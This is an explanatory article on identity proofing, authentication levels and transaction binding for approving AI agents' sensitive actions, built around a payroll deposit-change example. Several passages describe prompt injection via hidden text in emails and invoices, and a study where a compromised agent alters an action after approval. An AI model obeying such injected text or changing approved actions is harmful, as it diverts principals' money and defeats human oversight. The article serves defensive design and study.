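# Verifying the human behind an AI agent's sensitive actions: identity assurance and proof of personhood

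## What has to be verified when an agent acts for a person

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on outside services for a person or an organisation. Agents now pay bills, change account details, file expenses and publish software. Some of these actions are sensitive, meaning that a wrong one causes serious harm or is hard to reverse. Engineers, researchers and officials have proposed that a verified human should approve sensitive actions before they complete, but they disagree about what "verified" should mean. Some critics think any such check is a mistake.

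Part of the difficulty is how agents take instructions. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, compares agents with older software. When someone presses a button or fills in a form on an ordinary website, they leave a clear record of what they asked for. An agent may instead receive a long forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken command, and have to infer from that what it has permission to do.

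An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The approver is the human asked to permit an action, often the principal but sometimes an employee authorised to act for the principal. The relying party is the service that must decide whether to carry out the action, such as a bank or a payroll system. The term "relying party" comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the country's digital identity guidelines.

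Relying parties already have trouble with agents. In October 2026, Mills reported in Axios's *Scoop* (2026) that agents no bank had vetted were getting into customers' accounts at US banks. Customers had often given the agents a username or password, she explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Shrivastav, summarizing the Axios report in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, writes that the banks struggle to tell an agent from a human customer and to find out whether the customer consented.

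### A salary of $4,200 a month

Suppose an employee who takes home $4,200 a month opens an account at a new bank and asks her agent to have her pay sent there. She is the principal, and her employer's payroll system is the relying party. She is also the natural approver, though her employer could have someone in human resources approve the change instead. If the change sends her pay to the wrong account, she may not notice until payday, when $4,200 is already gone. If she misses it for a second month, the loss is $8,400.

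Some commercial agents can already change where an employee's pay is sent. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, lists the actions open to its employee-facing agent in *Self-Service Agent Tools*. The agent can add or edit a bank account and change the rules that divide an employee's pay among accounts. Employees must review and confirm a summary before the agent submits changes to their work goals, but the entries for bank accounts mention no such step. The security requirements for each tool are in a separate report, so an employer may well have other controls in place. Oracle's *Set Up Personal Payment Methods During Onboarding with AI Assistance* describes a similar assistant that guides new hires in the United States through entering the first account for their pay.

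### Four questions about the human

When the request reaches the payroll system, four separate things may be in doubt.

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real and unique human is behind an agent, without showing which one. Uniqueness matters because one person with a thousand accounts could otherwise pass for a thousand people. For a salary change, this proof does little by itself, since billions of people could legitimately provide it.

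Identity proofing establishes who a person is, usually once, when they enrol. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), an applicant presents evidence of their identity to the organisation that will issue their login credentials, and NIST defines three levels for the strength of the result. An employer does something similar when it inspects a new hire's passport.

Authentication checks whether the person using a service now is the same person who used it before. NIST says a successful login gives reasonable assurance of this. A service can also require a fresh or stronger check before a sensitive action, known as step-up authentication. NIST's protections address the theft of passwords and keys, but not people who willingly hand them over, because very few technical controls can detect that. An employee who types her password into an agent's chat window has handed it over, and if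 the agent logs in with it, the payroll system will record a successful login by her.

Authorisation here concerns whether that human approved this action. NIST's *Glossary* uses the word for a decision to grant access, typically an automated one that depends on a person's attributes. In that sense, the payroll system authorises the change as soon as it finds that employees may edit their own bank details. But the employee cares whether she agreed to this account number, and a rule about a class of people and a class of actions doesn't establish that.

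A yes to one of these questions is poor evidence for a yes to the next. The glossary gives an example that doesn't involve AI. A customer logs in to her bank, leaves the browser window open, and clicks a malicious link in an email, which makes her browser request a large transfer. She is real, the bank knows her name, and she logged in properly a few minutes earlier, but she never approved the transfer.

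### Five ways the change could go wrong

The table sets five possible failures of the salary change against the four questions, with the true answer in each case.

| What goes wrong | Is a human behind the request? | Is the account holder who the records name? | Is the account holder the one there now? | Did the account holder approve this change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
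| An injected email supplies a fraudster's account number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief directs the agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone opened the payroll account under a false identity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No accountable person stands behind the agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Misreading is the most ordinary of these failures. If the employee has both a current account and a savings account at the new bank, the agent might pick the wrong one. It might also misread a digit on a photographed cheque, or move half her pay when she meant all of it. Workday warns that its Payroll agent, a different product, can occasionally misinterpret questions, and advises users to check results against the original records before acting on them. In all these examples, everyone is who they appear to be, but the agent makes a change the employee didn't approve.

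The injected email is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that someone has planted and follows it as an instruction. While searching the employee's mailbox for her new account number, the agent might find both the bank's welcome message and a fraudster's email with hidden text directing it to use a different account. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that the available defences try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. The centre compares the model to a confusable deputy, a program that acts with someone's authority and can be manipulated into using that authority for an outsider's benefit.

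RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a similar case in which a very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000, and an invoice arrives with hidden text giving new bank details. The owner clicked on nothing and did not personally approve the payment, but did give the agent authority to pay invoices. It is unclear whether that authority covers a payment the agent made on a fraudster's instructions. Similarly, the employee asked for a change of account, so this failure also concerns approval, specifically how much hers covered.

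Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Later the same month, Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign that used prompt injection against email agents. Both firms sell email protection, and their findings show only that criminals think the attempt is worth making, not that any agent obeyed the hidden instructions.

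Thieves were diverting salaries well before AI agents existed. A 2018 US government warning, IC3's *Cybercriminals Utilize Social Engineering Techniques To Obtain Employee Credentials*, describes criminals who stole payroll logins by phishing, changed the bank details, and set up mail rules to hide the alerts from the employee. In a more recent campaign against employees in Canada, according to Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755*, thieves probably used search results to lure people to a fake Microsoft 365 login page. The page relayed the real login as it happened and captured the session token, which keeps a browser logged in, so the thieves needed neither the password nor the second factor. They then wrote to human resources as the employee. In one case they got back instructions for changing the direct deposit, signed in to Workday as the victim, and redirected a paycheck.

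With an agent connected to the account, a thief could replace some of that work with a single request. The failure would be in authentication, which should establish that the person making the request is the one who enrolled. A personhood check would not stop the thief, because he is a real and unique human, and the identity on file correctly names the employee.

A false identity produces the opposite failure. If the employee never activated her online payroll account, a fraudster with her date of birth and tax number could register it first. Every later login would correctly show that the same person had returned, and that person would sincerely approve the change of bank account. The failure is in identity proofing at enrolment, and stronger logins afterwards would only protect the impostor's control of the account. New hires are harder to check because the employer has no earlier bank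 account to compare with the first one.

The remaining failure, an agent with no accountable person behind it, can result from common practices. South criticises a method of open registration that lets any program obtain credentials from a service, which creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Inside companies, the problem is often that many programs share one secret key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared keys and 21.9% for those that give agents their own identities. If an agent using a shared key redirects the salary, the log may show only that key. The agent cannot answer for the loss because it has no legal personhood, and its authority has to come from a human or an organisation.

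This failure depends on whether there is a human at all. But an employer trying to recover $4,200 also needs a name, so knowing that some human exists solves only part of the problem. One of the main disagreements between supporters of named and of anonymous approval is how large that part is.

### Hashes, signatures, passkeys and tokens

Most of the proposed remedies draw on the same few technical parts.

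A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a text. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the text is a single line or a whole contract. NIST requires that it be infeasible to find a text that produces a given fingerprint, or to find two texts that share one. If someone changes one digit of the employee's account number, the fingerprint changes completely.

A digital signature relies on two related keys. The employee's phone keeps the private key secret, while anyone may hold the public key. To sign an instruction to pay her salary into a certain account, the phone hashes the instruction and combines the hash with the private key. The payroll system then uses her public key to check the signature against the instruction, and the check succeeds only if exactly that text was signed with her private key. A valid signature also makes it harder for her to deny later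 that she signed, but it does not show that she read the instruction. Nor does a signature alone prevent replay. Someone who had recorded her signed instruction from last year could send it again, and it would still pass the check.

Passkeys prevent replay at login. A passkey is a private signing key for a single website, which a person unlocks with a gesture, a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. When the employee logs in, the payroll system sends her phone a challenge, a random value that it will not use again. She unlocks the key, the phone signs the challenge together with the website's address, and the payroll system checks the signature. A recorded signature won't work for a later login because the challenge will be different. A signature made on a fake login page won't work either, because it contains the wrong address, which is why Microsoft recommends such methods against the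 thefts in Canada. However, the challenge in an ordinary login is only a random value with no account number in it, so her signature is evidence that she is present but not that she agreed to the change.

Delegated access, usually through the OAuth standard, gives an agent its own limited token instead of the user's password. The agent sends the employee to the payroll system's own login page, where she logs in and sees which permissions the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the payroll system issues a token that works only for those permissions and, in a careful design, expires soon. The agent never learns her password, the payroll system can record that the agent acted on her behalf, and she can cancel the token at any time.

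Password sharing, by contrast, leaves a service unable to tell who did what. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, argues that this undermines accountability. Bank of America has told its customers to stop sharing passwords, as Collins reported in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (2026). The NIST post predicts that consumers will keep doing it until the secure option is also the easy one, which seems right.

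Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it. NIST points to a remedy in which the agent must also prove that it holds a particular key. A harder problem is that a token can permit too much. When an agent works on an employee's behalf in what Workday (2026) calls Delegate Mode, the software applies the employee's own permissions, which include changing her bank account. A token that lets the agent change the account number also lets it enter a fraudster's number.

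### Four positions

Supporters of named approval want a person with a proven real-life identity to approve each sensitive action, so that an identifiable person is accountable for it. Supporters of anonymous personhood hold that a relying party often needs to know only that a real and unique human is behind the agent, and that the name can stay private. Others want the human to sign a mandate in advance that limits what the agent may do, and then let the agent act within those limits without asking again. Opponents of requiring identity checks before an action can complete argue that they sacrifice too much privacy and exclude too many people.

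## The case for a named approver: identity assurance levels

Supporters of named approval argue that after a loss, the employer needs the name of whoever agreed to the change. NIST gives a similar reason for identity proofing in general. Its list of situations in which an online service needs to tie activity to a known person includes financial transactions and actions risky enough that someone must be accountable for them, such as changing the rate at which a dam releases water.

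Requiring a named approver should deter some thieves, because a person who has shown a passport and had their face compared with it can expect investigators to find them. With a name on record, an employer can also trace a change of account back through the agent to whoever authorized the agent. That person will find it hard to deny the approval later. This protection is called non-repudiation, which NIST defines as the capability to protect against someone falsely denying that they performed a transaction.

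NIST has asked the public how such ideas apply to agents. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The call for comments (NIST, 2026) included questions about the auditing and non-repudiation of agents, and several identity verification companies replied or joined the debate.

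### What the identity firms argue

Persona verifies people's identities online for other companies. In *Our comments to NIST* (Wilkinson, 2026), its director of government affairs argues that companies still design their security as if a human were present whenever a tool acts for them. But a user can legitimately give an agent everything a login requires, and the agent can then widen the scope of its work without the user seeing. Persona wants a verified human or organisation to sponsor every agent, with a strong identity check at delegation and a record linking each action to the sponsor. Otherwise, Wilkinson writes, an audit trail shows what happened but not "who is actually accountable".

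Pindrop, which sells fraud detection and caller authentication tools largely for contact centres, sent NIST its comments on the concept paper in a letter of 1 April (Pindrop, 2026). Two weeks later, its head of research explained the firm's view in *NIST Is Right* (Khoury, 2026). He calls the human's authorisation the "root of trust" for everything the agent does next. If someone fakes it, perhaps by imitating a voice on a call, those actions can all still look technically valid. Companies should therefore be able to establish who approved a delegation, how they obtained the approval, what level of assurance it had and what conditions applied.

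NextgenID's *IAL3 and the Identity Assurance Problem in Agentic AI* recommends the strictest requirement. The company provides identity proofing at IAL3, the highest of NIST's three identity assurance levels, and it argues that the human behind an agent should have passed that level when the agent's work ends in, for example, a decision on federal benefits or a query to a police database. Its main reason is that one human authorisation can lead to thousands of actions by an agent, and any doubt about who the human was applies to all of them.

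This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The expected loss from a mistaken identity is roughly the chance of the mistake, times the number of actions that depend on it, times the loss from each. Suppose proofing lets through one impostor in 1,000. For an employee who can redirect only her own pay, the expected loss is 0.001 × 1 × $4,200, or $4.20. For a payroll manager whose agent can redirect 1,000 such salaries, it is $4,200. Stricter proofing would reduce the chance of a mistake, but the employer can also reduce the number of actions that depend on the identity. Capping the manager's agent at ten changes would cut the expected loss to $42 without any new identity check. NextgenID also wants each grant of authority to be narrow, time-limited and revocable.

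All three firms sell identity checks of the kind they recommend, and each places the decisive check at the point where its own product is used. Persona emphasises identity verification at delegation, Pindrop phone calls and video meetings, and NextgenID attended proofing. Wilkinson acknowledges that Persona has a direct interest. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists other organisations building approval layers for agents, including the FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards, and the face-verification firm iProov.

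The argument could be right despite the firms' commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence, and there is little. None of the three firms measures how much fraud a named approver prevents. NextgenID's figures are about readiness, such as the 18% of security leaders who are highly confident that their identity systems can handle agents. The claim that naming an approver deters fraud is plausible, but plausibility is its main support. Deterrence should work better on an employee tempted to cheat than on a foreign gang using someone else's documents.

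The firms also ask for less than the strongest version of named approval, in which an identified person approves each sensitive action. Persona would accept an organisation as the sponsor. NextgenID would let one strongly authenticated session authorise hours of work and send the agent back to the human only when a task falls outside the original grant. Khoury's recommendations also mostly concern approving the delegation.

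### How NIST grades evidence

NIST requires a credential service provider, the organisation that checks identities and issues logins, to first collect evidence and enough personal details to single out one person. These details must include a government identifier, such as a Social Security number. The provider then validates the evidence by confirming that it is genuine and that the details match the records of a reliable source. Finally, it verifies that the evidence belongs to the applicant, which should catch someone using a stolen passport that passed validation.

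NIST sorts evidence into three grades, which it writes in capitals.

| Grade | What the issuer must have done | What the evidence must carry | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | Followed formal procedures to confirm the person's identity | A name, plus a reference number, a facial image or other biometric, or enough details to single out the person | Bank account, phone account, company ID card |
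| STRONG | Followed written procedures under recurring oversight by a regulator or public body | A name, a unique reference, and a facial image or other biometric | Physical driver's licence |
| SUPERIOR | Met the same oversight requirement and enrolled the person in an attended session | A name, a unique reference, a facial image or other biometric, and digitally signed data | US passport, mobile driver's licence |

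The grades can be counterintuitive. A plastic driver's licence is STRONG, but the version on a phone is SUPERIOR because a computer can check the issuer's signature on it. A company ID card is only FAIR, even though the employer may have screened its holder thoroughly. An employer that relied on its own badge would have enough evidence for IAL1 but not for IAL2.

### IAL1 is no longer the level without proofing

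NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* requires a provider at IAL1 to collect one piece of evidence of any grade, although a FAIR piece must either be digitally verifiable by the provider or carry a portrait or other biometric. The provider can validate the evidence by checking digital signatures, scanning a document's physical security features, or having trained staff inspect it. It must also check the applicant's personal details against an authoritative or credible source.

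The provider then has several ways to match the applicant to the evidence. It can send a code to an address linked to the evidence and ask the applicant to return it. It can make a tiny deposit in the applicant's bank account and ask for the amount, or have the applicant log in to an account linked to the evidence. It can also compare faces, though NIST leaves automated face matching optional at this level. IAL1 is meant to stop mass automated enrolment, invented identities, and people who have obtained someone else's personal details.

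IAL1 has required identity proofing since NIST revised its guidelines in July 2025. People often still describe it as involving no checks, which was true under the previous revision, from 2017. That revision didn't require proofing at IAL1 and said that services should treat whatever the applicant entered as unverified. NIST now has a separate category below IAL1, "no identity proofing", for services that need none. A payroll supplier that advertises "IAL1" could be using either definition, so an employer should ask which revision it means.

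### Three ways to reach IAL2

IAL2 requires one FAIR and one STRONG piece of evidence, two STRONG pieces, or a single SUPERIOR piece. The employee could present her driver's licence and her bank account, or her passport alone. The passport counts as SUPERIOR only if the provider checks the digital signature on its data. If the provider can only inspect the printed page, the passport counts as STRONG and she needs a second piece of evidence. Unless she is in an on-site session with a member of staff, the provider must match her to every piece she presents. NIST describes three pathways for this matching and recommends that providers offer more than one.

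On the non-biometric pathway, a member of staff, rather than software, can compare the employee's face with the portrait on her licence. They can do this in person, over live video, or later from images she has submitted. Alternatively, the provider can post a code to her home after confirming the address with an authoritative source. NIST considers posted codes a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks because they slow the attacker down, but warns that relatives and close associates can intercept them.

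On the digital evidence pathway, the employee shows that she controls an account or a digital document. For her bank account, she could log in or report the amount of a small deposit sent to it. For a mobile driver's licence, she would unlock the wallet on her phone and present the signed data. A passport doesn't work on this pathway because its holder has no way to unlock it, so she would have to present it through another pathway.

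The biometric pathway uses software to compare a live sample from the applicant, usually a facial image, with one on the evidence or in the issuer's records.

Two people with the same IAL2 status may therefore have passed different checks. One may have matched a passport photograph, while the other returned a code mailed to her home, which someone else in the household could have opened. NIST requires providers that offer several pathways to record which one they used and make this available to relying parties, but a payroll system that checks only the assurance level ignores that information.

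IAL3 is a stronger check than IAL2, but both require verification. At IAL2, NIST requires the provider to validate the evidence and verify that it belongs to the applicant, which conflicts with NextgenID's claim that a chain of authority starting from IAL2 starts from "an unverified claim". Even at IAL3, NIST lets providers collect missing details from the applicant as long as they validate them, although NextgenID contrasts IAL3 with systems that rely on details the applicant supplies.

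### What IAL3 adds

IAL3 requires no more documents than IAL2, but the applicant must attend a session with a trained member of staff at a site the provider controls. NIST allows the staff member to take part remotely through a kiosk with a high-resolution video link, provided they can clearly see everything the applicant does with the evidence. The provider must match the applicant to the strongest piece of evidence according to NIST's detailed text, but to all of the evidence according to its summary table.

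The provider must also collect and keep a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. When collecting it in person, staff look for materials such as putty or glue that could disguise the sample's source. The provider then hands over or registers the applicant's first login device in person. If this happens in a separate session, the provider must compare a new biometric with the one from the proofing session to prevent someone else from collecting the device.

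NIST gives non-repudiation as one of the reasons for requiring the provider to keep the biometric. If a payroll manager later claimed that an impostor had enrolled in her name, the provider could compare her fingerprint with the stored one. This requirement is the clearest support in the guidelines for named approval, and also the one that privacy advocates have most reason to object to.

### Choosing a level for the payroll system

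In NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organisation starts from the harm an impostor could do, then considers the harm the identity check itself could do. Supporters of named approval sometimes treat the highest assurance level as the natural goal instead.

The employer would first describe the payroll service and divide its users into groups. Employees can change their own bank details, while payroll managers can change anyone's. For each group, the employer would then assess how much harm an intruder could do by logging in as a member. NIST requires organisations to consider at least five kinds of harm: disruption to their work, damage to reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. A limited effect counts as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high. NIST sets no dollar thresholds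 but recommends that organisations set their own. Losing a month's pay could reasonably count as serious for an employee who has rent to pay.

The employer must then combine the ratings into one for each group. Suppose it rates the employee group moderate for financial loss and for access to information, low for the employer's own work and for reputation, and none for safety. Taking the highest rating gives moderate. Averaging the ratings, with none as 0, low as 1 and moderate as 2, gives 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, which is closer to low. NIST permits either method, provided the organisation documents its choice and applies it consistently.

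The choice matters because the combined rating determines the initial level. Low impact leads to IAL1, moderate to IAL2 and high to IAL3. In this example, changing how the ratings are combined could be enough to move the employee group from IAL2 to IAL1.

NIST's description of typical IAL2 users covers people who can view and change financial information, and its example, "a direct deposit location", is almost exactly the salary case. The IAL1 description is for services in which users cannot commit fraud directly and cannot receive payments until someone has completed an offline or manual process. An employer that telephoned each employee before paying into a new account might therefore be able to justify IAL1.

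If an employer has someone in human resources approve account changes, that approver may need a higher level than the employee whose pay is at stake. The IAL3 description includes direct access to multiple highly sensitive records, which fairly describes a payroll manager's access to a company's payroll.

These results may change, because the employer must next assess how the chosen level would affect privacy, user experience and the particular threats it faces, a step NIST calls tailoring. A face scan might give an outside company a copy of documents that the employer already holds. Some employees may have no smartphone or passport, and NIST requires a way to serve people of all capabilities, resources and degrees of access to technology. NIST also mentions that some benefits programmes face fraud within families. An employer with the same worry would have reason to avoid codes sent by post.

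After these assessments, the employer can raise or lower the level, or keep it and change the checks. NIST distinguishes two kinds of change:

- A compensating control replaces a requirement that the organisation can't meet or has good reason not to. If some employees lack the usual documents, the employer could accept weaker ones and review changes of bank account more strictly.
- A supplemental control adds protection against a specific threat. The employer could accept only logins that resist phishing, or repeat the identity proofing when an attempt to get into an account looks suspicious.

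The employer records its decisions and reasons in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement. It must then keep evaluating the results, and NIST recommends tracking the rate of fraud and the share of people who fail or abandon proofing. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to trade privacy against security, so two employers with the same payroll software could both follow the process and settle on different levels. NIST therefore does not require IAL2 for changes of direct deposit, although most employers would start there.

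### How well the levels fit agents

An identity assurance level describes a human. NIST tried to word the 2017 revision generally enough that it might one day extend to devices. The current revision limits "subject" to natural persons, and NIST says it does not explicitly address access to APIs on a person's behalf, which is how many agents reach outside services. The term "IAL2 agent" is therefore mistaken, as NextgenID points out, because the level can apply only to the human who delegated authority to the agent.

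NIST has not settled which controls should apply to the agent itself. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the guidelines, thinks software acting for humans will require a new set of controls, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*. The centre behind the concept paper has released a summary of the comments it received and, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now takes feedback on a rolling basis. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on the subject in October.

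The levels are also coarse. An organisation chooses one for each service and group of users, so checking a payslip and redirecting a whole salary normally require the same level. NIST lets an organisation split a service and offer the less sensitive functions at a lower level, so an employer could require a stricter check for changes of bank account. But the split is by type of action, so a change to the employee's real new account would get the same check as a change to a fraudster's account, because the two differ only in the account number the agent enters.

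NIST wrote the guidelines primarily for government. It had in mind mainly members of the public seeking benefits and outside partners who need access to government systems. Federal agencies must follow the risk process for all their online services. Private companies may adopt it, and an employer can learn a good deal from it, but the guidelines don't require the employer or its payroll supplier to use it.

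The biggest difficulty is timing. Suppose the employee passes IAL3 proofing in March and someone redirects her pay in November. The March record is good evidence that the account is hers, but it doesn't show who was using the account in November or what that person saw before approving the change. The stored fingerprint can refute a false claim about who enrolled, but not a claim that she never agreed to the new bank account number. Repeating the proofing would show that she was present again, but not what she had agreed to.

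The more careful supporters recognise that identity proofing is not enough on its own. NextgenID wants the strongest level of authentication whenever a human delegates authority, and writes that otherwise "the proofing is wasted the moment the door is breached." Khoury wants companies to treat each human approval as a separate identity event. The promise that nobody can deny an approval depends on a proofed person, a login that only this person can use, and a record that ties the login to the exact change.

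### Which of the five failures proofing addresses

Identity proofing helps most against false identities. Even IAL1 would make it harder for a fraudster to register the employee's unused payroll account, because he would need a piece of evidence and a way to show that it was his, as well as her personal details. After successful proofing, the provider must send a notice to an address it has validated. If that address is the real employee's, she has a chance to object before payday. IAL2 and IAL3 add protection against forged and stolen documents, though how well they resist deepfakes is a separate question.

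Identity proofing helps when an agent has no accountable person behind it, but only if the relying party can link the agent to the person who was proofed. A shared key breaks that link, however carefully the company has checked its staff. Persona's demand for a sponsor is meant to address this gap. An organisation may be a good enough sponsor for recovering money, since a company is usually easier to find and sue than one of its employees.

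Identity proofing mostly can't stop a thief who directs the agent through someone else's account, because that is an authentication failure. Better proofing of the account's owner even makes the thief's requests look more trustworthy. The employer may stop him if it repeats the proofing when something looks suspicious, or if he has to reset the owner's login and the provider compares his face with her stored biometric.

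Identity proofing doesn't prevent the loss when the agent misreads the request or follows instructions injected into an email. The audit trail correctly leads to the employee, but in the injection case she is the victim. It would help the employer more to learn who opened the account that received the money. Another bank has that person's name on record, because US rules already require banks to identify their customers. That bank's identity check, which doesn't involve the employee or her agent, matters most for tracing the loss.

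## Tying an approval to one exact action

Identity proofing usually happens long before a sensitive action, so the full version of named approval adds a fresh check when the action is requested. If an employee's agent asks the payroll system to replace her bank account, the system would wait until she approves the change herself. NIST has detailed rules for making such a check hard for anyone else to pass, but they don't tie the check to a particular account number. That requires a separate technique called transaction binding.

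### The three authentication assurance levels

NIST grades logins separately from identities. An authentication assurance level, or AAL, describes how confident a service can be that the person logging in controls an authenticator registered to the account. An authenticator is whatever the person logs in with, such as a password, a device that generates codes, or a passkey. NIST calls this confidence basic at AAL1, high at AAL2 and very high at AAL3.

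| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors (something the person knows, has or is) | One | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
| Resistance to phishing | Not required | The service must offer it as an option | Required |
| Keys that can leave their device | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Explicit response to each request | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |

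NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines a login method as phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets and valid codes away from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance. Passkeys qualify, but codes that people type by hand don't, because a fake site can pass them on to the real one. NIST also forbids services from sending login codes by email, partly because an intruder may need only a password to read them. Agents are another reason to avoid emailed codes, since an agent that can search the employee's mailbox can read them.

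Many consumer passkeys sync through a cloud account, which copies the private key between the owner's devices so the same passkey works on each. NIST accepts synced passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3, which requires the private key to stay inside protected hardware, such as a chip in the phone or a USB security key.

IAL3 requires a biometric, but AAL3 does not. At AAL3, the security key counts as something the person has, and the other factor can be a password or a PIN. NIST also requires services that use biometrics for login to offer an alternative without them. A payroll manager could have her fingerprint on file from IAL3 proofing and still log in at AAL3 with a security key and a PIN.

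### Step-up authentication

A login can be hours old by the time an agent takes a sensitive action. An employee who logs in at AAL3 at 9 a.m. may still have a valid session at 4 p.m., when her agent enters the new account number. NIST recommends ending an AAL3 session after 15 minutes without activity from the user, but a payroll system may count the agent's activity as hers.

A step-up check just before the change of account would deal with this, and it should also help against thieves like those in Canada, who captured session tokens. A thief with a stolen session still can't use the passkey on the employee's phone. He would have to trick her into using it, or persuade someone in human resources to make the change.

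NIST describes stepping up as raising the authentication level of the whole session. Suppose the employee steps up to AAL3 at 10:00 to download a tax form. If her agent shares the session, it could change her bank account at 10:05 without another check. The payroll system can prevent this by requiring a new check for every bank account change.

### Authentication intent

AAL3 also requires what NIST calls authentication intent, which seems to be what named approval needs. A login process demonstrates intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each authentication request, such as by pressing a button on a security key, reinserting the key or re-entering a PIN. This is meant to make it harder for malware to use the key without its owner's knowledge. NIST warns that a face scan doesn't always count, because a phone's camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else.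 In that case, the service must add an explicit step, such as tapping a button.

This shows an intent to log in, but it isn't tied to any action that follows. Suppose the employee asks to see a payslip just as her agent asks to change her bank account. The payroll system would send a random challenge for either request. If the agent's request arrived first, she could easily answer its challenge thinking it was for her payslip.

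The signature would show that someone who had her key and could unlock it responded to the challenge. Only the payroll system's log would connect that challenge to the change of account, so if she disputed the change, the evidence of what she approved would come from her employer's records.

### Transaction binding, step by step

Transaction binding replaces the random challenge with one that the relying party computes from the action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built and tested. A gateway sits between the agent and the services it uses, out of the agent's reach. If the payroll system were the gateway, a change of account would go as follows.

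1. The agent asks for the change. The payroll system writes the request out in a fixed format and stores it:

```
employee:     1047
action:       replace deposit account
new account:  40718825
share of pay: 100%
expires:      1 December 2026, 10:15
```

2. The payroll system hashes this text with SHA-256. Call the 64-character result *h*.
3. It computes a challenge by hashing *h* together with a number for this approval and a random value that it will not use again: *c* = SHA-256(*h*, approval number, random value).
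4. It sends a page showing the stored request to the employee's phone, without going through the agent. She reads the page and unlocks her passkey, and the phone signs *c* together with the payroll system's web address.
5. The payroll system uses her public key to check that the signature covers *c*. If it does, the system marks the approval as used and carries out the stored request.

Suppose a compromised agent waits until she has approved, then resubmits the request with one digit of the account number changed, making it 40718826. The new text has a different hash, which produces a different challenge. Her phone never signed that challenge, so the payroll system rejects the request. The agent would have to ask her to approve the new number, and she could refuse.

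In Kodathala and colleagues' simulated attacks, an agent that changed the details after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and never when it covered the exact action. This result follows from the design, but few of the tools that developers use to build agents tie approvals to exact actions. The researchers could measure whether approvals were tied this way in eight approval mechanisms from such tools. Three passed, one resisted only some changes, and four let someone alter the action after a human had approved it. They judged that none of the tools produced a record of approval that an outsider could verify.

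The technique works with existing passkeys because a passkey signs whatever challenge it receives. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses the same technique to sign mandates in advance.

The fixed format in the first step needs to specify exactly how numbers are written. "100%" and "1.0" mean the same share of her pay but have different hashes, so a genuine approval would fail if two systems wrote the number differently. Kodathala and colleagues describe this weakness in a Microsoft toolkit, where three of five sample decimal numbers would hash differently in software written in another programming language. The error is safe because it blocks the action, but it could repeatedly block an action the employee really approved.

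Leaving a field out is a more dangerous mistake because the signature protects only what goes into the hash. If the request omitted the share of pay, the employee might approve sending $200 a month to a savings account, and the agent could then send all $4,200 there without invalidating her approval.

### How existing standards compare

A 2018 EU regulation requires remote payments to use a form of transaction binding called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise it, the payer must see the amount and the payee while authenticating, and any change to either must invalidate the authentication code. A code issued for a $4,200 payment would therefore be invalid if the amount changed to $42,000.

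Dynamic linking doesn't fit the change of salary account well, however, because the change moves no money and so there is no amount to link. By the time the employer pays its staff, the fraudster's account number is already in the payroll file. The employer could approve exactly the payments in that file and still send the employee's salary to the fraudster.

*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard from the web standards consortium W3C, brings a similar idea to browsers. Its stated goal is to provide cryptographic evidence that the user has confirmed the details of a transaction. The request format, reproduced in Chromium's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, has fields for a challenge, the payee's name and web address, and the payment instrument, such as a card. Chrome on Android already has a dialog for these confirmations, and Chromium's *Intent to Ship* announced a redesign.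 The standard is for making payments, so it has no field for the account where an employee wants to receive her salary.

RFC 9470 extends OAuth with step-up authentication. If the agent's token comes from a login that is too weak or too old, the payroll system refuses the request and states what kind of login it requires and how recent it must be. The agent's software then sends the employee to log in again and receives a new token that records how and when she did so. The payroll system can therefore require an AAL3 login within the last minute. But the exchange contains no account number, so the new token works equally well for her real account and for a fraudster's.

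Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a person approve a request on a different device from the one that made it. The agent's software sends a request to the employee's login provider, which sends a prompt to her phone. If she agrees, the software receives a token. This suits agents well because the employee doesn't need to be at the computer where the agent is working.

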